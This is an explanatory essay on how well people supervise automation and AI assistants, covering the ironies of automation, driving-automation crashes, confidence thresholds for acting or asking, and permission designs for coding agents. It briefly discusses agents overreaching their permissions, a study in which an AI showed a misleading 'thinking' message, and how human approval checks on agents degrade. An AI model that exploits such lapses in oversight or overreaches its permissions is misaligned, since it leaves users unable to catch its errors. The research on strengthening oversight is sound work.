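People are bad at watching automation, which is one of the tasks left to them. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also compensate for a fault, so that operators don't see it until it is beyond control.

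Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. This claim is about how well operators can handle a failure, not total harm, which also depends on how many failures the automation prevents.

Bainbridge thought a plant operator could not check a computer that made better decisions than the operator could. This part of the analysis fits intent predictors poorly, because email users know what they wanted and so are better placed to check a prediction. They may still lack other knowledge that a check requires, such as whether a deadline in a lawyer's letter is binding.

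### The dispute over the lumberjack effect

Later researchers tested a related idea, the lumberjack effect, named after the observation that taller trees fall harder. The idea is that a higher degree of automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. The degree is higher when a system does more of the work, for instance when it chooses an action instead of only analysing information.

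In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them published with another colleague in 2014. It supported both halves of the prediction. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between the degree of automation and people's performance was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and they had to take over. More automation also tended to reduce situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the system and its surroundings are doing. These losses were greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, as an email assistant does when it starts acting instead of only suggesting.

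However, the meta-analysis can't show whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and total harm depends on that. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by whether they differed significantly, but didn't measure how large the differences were. It also compared systems that differed in how much of the work they did, not in how accurate they were.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results applied to complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments included people who weren't students, and that those four gave little support to the effect. But only one of the four measured how people performed the main task after a breakdown, so there was little evidence either way.

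*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. More automation increased the crews' situation awareness and didn't make them worse at handling failures.

Wickens and his co-authors objected to the choice of failure. The automation was software that guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure-relief system, and the failure was a valve that didn't close. The software itself kept working, so it is no surprise that having more of its help didn't hurt. They had four other objections:

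- The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so nobody could compare it with performance after a failure.
- The test of situation awareness asked which readings were important, not what the readings currently were.
- Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference.
- The crews' own ratings of how far automation left them out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.

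Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). The debate has since shifted to what should count as a failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions can be too narrow as well as too broad, and reviews three aviation events that don't fit a narrow definition.

The objection about the valve is strong for intent predictors, because the errors in question are the predictor's own. The nuclear experiment more closely resembles a case where a problem comes from outside while the assistant does its part correctly. It still shows that trained crews can understand a situation better with more automation, so doing less by hand needn't mean losing track of what is happening.

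*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (Pak, 2026) argues that researchers established the classic effects of automation only in people trained for a limited kind of task. Email users have no such training. Researchers don't yet know whether the effects are weaker, stronger or different among ordinary users of generative AI.

### A robot arm with deliberate errors

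Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023), in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared how people supervise a robot that infers what they want and one that does more of the work itself. Thirteen people used a remote robot arm to sort objects into coloured boxes. In shared control, they moved the arm close to an object. The robot used their gaze and the arm's position to infer which object they meant to pick up, and grasped it when they pressed a button. In supervisory control, the robot did the whole task in a planned order, and the person confirmed or corrected its actions.

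When the robot made no errors, people finished fastest and looked least when it did the most:

| Without errors | Manual | Shared control | Supervisory control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 116 seconds | 83 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Time spent looking at the relevant parts of the screen | 71% | 63% | 48% |

The researchers then had the robot make a mistake on one, two or three of the six actions in each task. It either chose the wrong object or box, or missed its grasp or placement. People failed 7 of 78 trials with supervisory control and 5 of 78 with shared control. The two-trial difference could easily be chance, so the lower engagement did no clear harm.

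This is reassuring only for systems that fail often. People have good reason to stay alert when at least one action in six is wrong, but the argument about total harm concerns rare errors. The tasks also took only a minute or two, and everyone had practised correcting the robot.

People were slow to give up supervisory control, the easier mode. When errors were occasional, 12 of the 13 participants preferred it. When errors were frequent, five still preferred it, and another five preferred to do everything by hand. Most were more willing to keep using the robot's help when its errors were easy to correct, which is consistent with the cost rule.

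### Two crashes with stationary cars

Partial driving automation has led to deaths in situations that the car failed to handle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, covers two cases in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving in BlueCruise, a mode in which drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road.

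On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in San Antonio hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway. Eight days later, another in Philadelphia hit two stationary cars in the left lane and killed their drivers. According to CNN (2026), neither the Ford drivers nor the automation braked or tried to steer away.

The NTSB reports that a witness in San Antonio had changed lanes to avoid the Honda. In Philadelphia, it reports, a driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars but then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. So an attentive driver could have noticed the obstacles, though not necessarily avoided them safely.

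The investigators concluded that over-reliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. In San Antonio, it led to distraction, probably by the car's navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was speeding, impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone. Collision Repair Mag quotes the finding that Ford's driver monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement". It missed some glances away from the road. The NTSB called for better monitoring, stronger federal standards and changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding and keep drivers attentive.

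These crashes fit the premise about rare tasks better than Nordhoff's interviews do. A stationary car in a fast lane doesn't give advance warning as snow does, so a driver who takes over only when they expect trouble will still miss it. But two crashes can't show whether BlueCruise increased harm overall, because we would also need to know how many crashes it prevented and how often similar drivers crash without it. A drunk driver looking at a phone would be dangerous without BlueCruise too. Research on how partial automation affects attention is also less clear-cut than these cases suggest. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed.

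### Taking over late

In the email calculation, every error is either caught in time or missed. But someone can notice an error and still act too late to prevent all the harm, because they first have to work out what is going on.

Bainbridge writes that operators who controlled process plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

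In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people did a simulated air traffic control task with automation that sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. Those whose automation did less of the work resolved these conflicts faster.

A simpler aid may help, but only while it works. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested automation that also highlighted aircraft possibly in conflict. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at detecting the main automation's failure, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to decide where to look.

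With email, even a small delay in correcting errors can cancel the benefit of a better assistant. Suppose users still catch 80% of the errors on rare messages but, having lost track of their correspondence, correct each one only after it has done half its usual harm. The 6.4 caught errors then cause 25 units of harm each, and total harm rises from 85.2 to 245.2. Total harm exceeds the old assistant's 99.6 once each caught error on a rare message causes more than 2.25 units. This assumes that users of the old assistant, who dealt with its errors every day, corrected them before they did any harm.

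### Losing skill

People can also lose the ability to recognise or correct an error, even when they look carefully. In the email example, if users check every rare message but recognise only half of the errors instead of 80%, harm is 205.2 units, even though they relaxed their checking only on routine mail.

Bainbridge expected both physical and mental skills to decline. An experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments, but after a long period of only monitoring, the same person may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Operators also find it harder to recall how the plant behaves when they use that knowledge less often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills.

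The recent evidence on generative AI is more about people failing to learn skills than losing them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) mentions research in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood the work well but learned the least. *Looks Fine to Me* raises a similar concern about less experienced programmers, who can use agents to produce code they couldn't evaluate themselves.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that people become less able to oversee AI. Its evidence includes studies in which people took a fluent style or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. These studies show that people use poor shortcuts, but not that they judged better before using AI. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same people on unaided work before and after months of using AI.

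How much skill matters also depends on the task. Few users will lose the ability to decide whether they want a newsletter, but someone who has let the assistant negotiate with a supplier for two years may no longer notice an unusually high price.

### When checking was already poor

The argument depends on users having caught a good share of errors to begin with. If they hadn't, checking less would let few additional errors through.

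Suppose users caught only 13.6% of the old email assistant's errors in every region, the same share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. The old assistant would then cause 430 units of harm, while the new one would cause 412.5 even if nobody checked it. In this example, the new assistant does less harm unchecked than the old one did if users caught less than about 17% of the old one's errors. If users still catch 20% of the new assistant's errors, it does less harm as long as they caught less than about a third of the old one's.

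Catch rates that low are plausible in some settings. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding* cites earlier research in which human oversight often became procedural, with little real checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence and was wrong more often than right. The model's help made people much more accurate on the questions it got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it got wrong. When the model was wrong, people who saw its answer adopted it more often than not.

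People in that study were answering questions, and email users may catch far more errors because they check against their own wishes. But a high average catch rate doesn't by itself show that supervision protected them. Suppose users of the old assistant caught 80% of errors on routine and unusual messages but only 20% on rare ones. Their average would be about 75%, because most errors were on routine messages. Yet the old assistant would cause 339.6 units of harm, slightly more than the 330 the new one would cause if its users caught only 20% of errors on every type of message.

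## Keeping supervision where the predictor is weak

In the email example, the more accurate assistant reduces harm only if users keep catching errors on rare messages. Developers can help by having the assistant ask about doubtful cases or by making those cases easier for users to recognise.

### When to act, ask or do nothing

A predictor that is unsure what its user wants can act anyway, ask first or do nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) works out which is best from the probability that the user wants the action and the value of each outcome. His example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, offer to do so, or wait.

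Suppose an email assistant has drafted a reply to a client. On a scale from 0 to 1, the outcomes might have these values for the user:

| Choice | User wants it sent | User doesn't want it sent |
|---|---|---|
| Send it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |

If g is the probability that the user wants the reply sent, the expected values are:

- Send it: g × 1 + (1 − g) × 0 = g
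- Ask first: g × 0.9 + (1 − g) × 0.9 = 0.9
- Do nothing: g × 0.5 + (1 − g) × 1 = 1 − 0.5g

Asking is better than doing nothing when 0.9 > 1 − 0.5g, which means g is above 20%. Sending is better than asking when g is above 90%. So the assistant should do nothing when g is below 20%, ask when g is between 20% and 90%, and send the reply when g is above 90%.

Both thresholds have the form

threshold = a / (a + b)

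where a is how much better the more cautious choice is if the user doesn't want the action, and b is how much better the bolder choice is if they do. For the upper threshold, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. If the action were filing a newsletter, which the user can easily move back, a wrong action might be worth 0.6 instead of 0. Then a would be only 0.3, and the assistant could act at 75%. For a very costly mistake, a question might use up only 0.01 of the scale instead of 0.1, and the threshold would rise to 99%.

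The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else. Questions are more disruptive then too. If that lowered the value of asking to 0.6, asking would never be the best choice, and the assistant should act when its confidence is above 67% and otherwise do nothing. Schiaffino (2006) describes a calendar agent that learns from the user's situation when to interrupt, instead of relying only on its confidence.

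A system can also do part of a task when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user.

The MIT mail clerk used the same three options. Maes and Kozierok call the lower threshold "tell-me" and the upper one "do-it". Users set both thresholds directly instead of putting a value on each outcome, but their choices still imply such values. Someone who sets "do-it" at 90% is acting as if sending an unwanted reply instead of asking is nine times as bad as asking an unnecessary question. LookOut let users set either the values or the thresholds.

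### Confident mistakes

These rules protect the user only if the system is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The mail clerk calculated its confidence from the most similar earlier messages:

confidence = (1 − (d₁ / n₁) / (d₂ / n₂)) × n / N

N is the number of earlier messages the predictor compares, and n is how many of them are similar enough to count. Of these n messages, n₁ led to the action it now predicts and n₂ led to a different one. The distances to the closest message of each kind are d₁ and d₂. A smaller distance means a more similar message.

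Suppose N is 5, and the user has set "tell-me" at 30% and "do-it" at 80%. For a lawyer's letter, only two earlier messages are similar enough. The user filed one, at a distance of 2, and answered the other, at a distance of 3. The program's confidence in filing the letter is (1 − 2/3) × 2/5, or about 13%. This is below the "tell-me" threshold, so the program neither files the letter nor suggests filing it.

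A supplier's notice of new bank details looks much like earlier invoices. All five messages are similar enough. The user filed four of them, the closest at a distance of 1, and answered the other, at a distance of 2. Confidence is now (1 − (1/4) / 2) × 5/5, or 87.5%, and the program files the notice without asking. It makes this mistake because the notice resembles messages the user filed.

Horvitz's rule fails in the same way. If the assistant is 95% confident in its reply to a type of message it gets right only 60% of the time, it will send the reply without asking. Sending is worth 0.6 on average, while asking is worth 0.9.

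Even calibrated confidence, which matches how often the system is right, may not prevent this. An assistant that is right 97.95% of the time and states 98% confidence for each of the 1,000 messages would be almost perfectly calibrated overall. But with a threshold of 90%, it would act on all 20 rare messages and get about eight wrong. Raising the threshold above 98% would make it ask about every newsletter. Confidence has to be calibrated separately for each kind of task, but the system has the fewest examples of rare tasks to learn from. Detecting when no known goal fits helps with some unfamiliar requests, but not with a notice that seems to fit a familiar pattern.

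### Showing confidence and the inferred goal

A system can also show its confidence and let the user decide how to use it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 people who predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made a prediction and then chose whether to use a model's instead. Half saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

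People who weren't shown the model's confidence chose the model about equally often at every confidence level. Those who were shown it chose the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, but their final predictions were no more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Participants were less accurate than the model even on the cases where it was least confident, so knowing which predictions were doubtful didn't help them much.

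Email users often do have something better, because they know what they wanted, so confidence figures might help them more than they helped these participants. The experiment can't show that, though. The figures also have to be right, as they were in this experiment, because a user who sees "95%" next to a wrongly filed notice has one more reason not to open it.

Nine other participants saw a chart of how much each fact about the person contributed to the prediction. The chart didn't change how they relied on the model or how accurate they were, but nine people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

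A robot can show its guess of a person's goal while there is still time to correct it. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues displayed the probability of each goal as a percentage. In an online study, 25 people watched the start of a robot arm's movement and chose whether to steer it or let it continue. Ten others controlled a real arm with a gamepad. Both groups steered less when they could see the percentages.

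The paper concludes that people intervened more when the robot's guess was wrong and let go more when it was right. However, its published figures give only the total amount of steering, which doesn't show whether people who steer less are saving effort on correct guesses or overlooking wrong ones.

Hoegerman and colleagues then changed how the robot interprets steering. If the screen shows the cup as the likely goal and the user keeps steering, the robot treats this as evidence that they want something else. While the user isn't steering, the robot gradually takes more control. In three kitchen tasks, 12 people needed to steer less with this version than with the display alone. The drawback is that the robot treats inactivity as agreement, so it also takes control when the user has looked away from the screen.

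### Teaching users where the system is weak

Users who know the weak regions in advance don't depend on the system to warn them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to find and describe such regions automatically:

- The researchers first record how people do the task alone and when they rely on the AI.
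- A program then represents each case as a point, with similar cases close together. It looks for groups of cases in which people would do better by changing their habit, for example by ignoring the AI where they usually follow it.
- A language model describes each group in words. The program finds cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the model revises it.
- New users learn the resulting rules before they start work.

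This training raised people's accuracy by 5.2% in a test where they looked for traffic lights in noisy road images with an AI's help. It had no effect on multiple-choice questions. Showing people the recommendations while they answered the questions, without training them first, made them perform worse.

In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe the AI's weak regions themselves. Only half did so accurately, and that half performed significantly better than the rest. This result is a reason to give people the descriptions, but it doesn't prove that being given a description works as well as working one out.

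The method needs many cases with known right answers, which are scarcest for rare tasks. It also requires each group to contain a minimum share of the cases, and rare mail, at 2% of messages, might fall below that minimum. A developer could combine mail from many users, but different users may want different things done with the same message. After an update, someone has to find the weak regions again.

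Training can also let people experience failures. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process using an automatic aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, although they still didn't check everything they needed to. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked little.

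If people form a lasting view of a system early, as Ellen Langer's idea of premature commitment suggests, training is a good time to show them failures. A new email user sees only about two rare messages in the first 100, but a short training session could include ten. The failures should come from the kinds of messages the predictor handles poorly, or users may learn to recheck the wrong ones.

### Responding to the user's trust

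Another approach is to change what the system shows according to how much the user trusts it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing invented patients. Each person worked through 30 problems, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. After every problem they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

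Doctors' trust in the AI affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. When trust was low, the supporting reasons reduced wrongful rejections by 13% to 31%. When trust was high, the opposing reasons reduced wrongful acceptances by 10% to 23%, and final decisions became more accurate. Opposing reasons helped less when the AI always gave them, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

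Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking did not help people with low trust. The message was also misleading, because the AI did no extra processing in that time.

This approach would be difficult to use with an email assistant. Users won't rate their trust after every message, and Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't reliably infer high or low trust from people's interactions with the AI. Their simulated AI was right only 64% to 71% of the time, so trust rose and fell. In the Beta model, trust in the email assistant settles at 96%. Such a user would almost always be above the threshold and so would see the opposing reasons almost all the time, but showing them constantly helped less. A better trigger might be high trust combined with a task on which the system is weak, but then the system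 has to detect which tasks those are.

### Planting known errors

Weapons and explosives are rare in airport baggage, so software adds images of them to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they caught the fake ones. This gives screeners practice and lets supervisors see who is missing the planted images. Supervisors still can't tell how many real threats get through, because nobody knows how many there were.

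Signal detection theory suggests that planting errors could help, because the best criterion for questioning an action is looser when errors are more common. The earlier user has a d′ of 2.5, treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, and adjusts to how common errors are. When 2% of the assistant's actions are wrong, this user catches 38% of errors. If the developer plants enough errors to make 10% of actions wrong, the user catches 64%. Out of 20 real errors in 1,000 actions, they catch about 13 instead of 8, but they also have 89 planted errors to review and wrongly question about 16 correct actions instead of 2.

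Those gains depend on which errors the developer plants, because people who often find common targets can still miss very rare ones. The planted errors must also be harmless, so the software must never actually send a planted reply, and it must restore any message it pretends to delete. If users learn to recognise the planted errors, they may become good at spotting only those.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting errors in the output of AI agents, and having organisations give people who miss one a break, a change of task or more training. It reports no experiment of its own. It also warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may aim for a good score instead of supervising well. In its study of hired testers, Anthropic planted dangerous commands to count how many the testers approved. It didn't test whether catching planted commands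 makes people better at catching later ones.

### Proposals for coding agents

Wu and colleagues asked developers when they want an agent to stop and check with them. About 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task, 66% wanted it to check ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 66% of those who answered mentioned reliability. A third wanted clearer limits on what the agent could do, and 19% wanted to be able to limit or undo the damage from its mistakes.

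On the basis of this survey, the researchers suggest several changes to agents, none of which they tested. Other studies have tested similar ideas, though not always with users:

| Proposal | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Match permissions to risk | In Yan's experiment, users who set their own rules blocked less overreach than users who judged every action |
| Adjust autonomy to the developer | Simulated developers only |
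| Confirm the goal and limits before starting | Yang and colleagues found that stated limits helped automatic checkers, but didn't test users |
| Choose better moments for confirmation | In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 48 users finished faster than with a single check at the end |
| Preview what an action will change | No direct test, though developers who inspect changes to code also approve fewer risky actions without close review |
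| Make actions reversible | No direct test |

Checkers miss some errors because the user never mentioned a limit. Confirming the goal with the user first could prevent some of these. It takes one question at the start instead of many along the way, and the user is still thinking about the task. But people can't always foresee which limits will matter, and if they have to confirm the goal before every small job, they might click through without reading.

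*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to check with its developer. The developer can set firm rules, such as never editing a certain folder. For everything else, a statistical model scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, earlier refusals and the agent's own confidence. In the example settings, the agent goes ahead silently if the score is above 0.90, asks if it is below 0.20, and in between goes ahead but lists the action for later review. Under Horvitz's rule, the agent would ask in that middle range.

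The researchers tested Hedwig on 11 changes to a small program, after training it on the simulated decisions of a cautious developer and of a permissive one. A language model judged that the cautious developer would want to review four of the changes and the permissive developer none. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with written instructions to ask about such changes, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four questions and Claude Code none. This was a single run with no real users, so it shows that the method can adapt but not that it helps anyone catch errors.

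A more serious problem is that Hedwig learns from approvals. Once developers have approved at least 90% of its actions, it infers that they want fewer questions. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so many of them would probably meet that threshold, whether or not they read what they approve. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which might distinguish those who read from those who don't. But for all three simulated developers whose weights the paper reports, it learned to give more weight to the agent's confidence, which would make a confident mistake more likely to go through.

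Making actions reversible can reduce harm without requiring anyone to predict errors or pay closer attention. In the earlier calculation, users who caught only 20% of errors suffered 330 units of harm, mostly because each uncaught error on a rare message caused 50 units. If the ability to undo such errors reduced the harm from each to 10 units, total harm would fall to 74, less than the old assistant's 99.6. But someone still has to notice the error while it can be undone. Holding each reply for an hour before sending it helps a user who checks the outbox within that hour, but not one who never learns that the lawyer wrote.

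### Fewer and better-placed requests

Most of these measures need the user's attention, and people pay less attention to requests as they become routine. Horvitz's calculation assumes that users answer correctly when the system asks. If they refuse only a share r of the actions they don't want, asking about an unwanted reply is worth r − 0.1 instead of 0.9. With the other values unchanged, asking can be the best choice only if r is above 30%. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and their catch rate fell as the session went on. With users that inattentive, an assistant would do better to act when it was more than 67% confident and otherwise leave the message alone.

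Asking less often can raise r, provided the remaining requests contain a larger share of the errors. For the email user with a d′ of 2.5 who adjusts to how common errors are, signal detection theory gives these results:

| Assistant asks about | Requests | Share that are wrong | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors caught on rare messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 1,000 | 2% | 38% | 7.9 | 3.1 |
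| Unusual and rare messages | 100 | 16% | 72% | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Rare messages only | 20 | 40% | 86% | 6.9 | 6.9 |

When the system makes a tenth as many requests, the user catches more errors, because a request is now a sign that something may be wrong. If the system asks only about rare messages, the user catches fewer errors in total but more of the most serious ones. These figures are for a user who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad and doesn't get tired. Tiredness would probably make asking about every message even less effective.

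The table also assumes that the assistant can identify rare messages. It will miss some, such as the notice that looks like an invoice. To help catch these, a developer can base approval on what the action would do, and require it whenever money would go to an account the user has never paid, even if the assistant is 99% sure that the user wants to pay. If that happens only two or three times in 1,000 messages, the user has time to phone the supplier.
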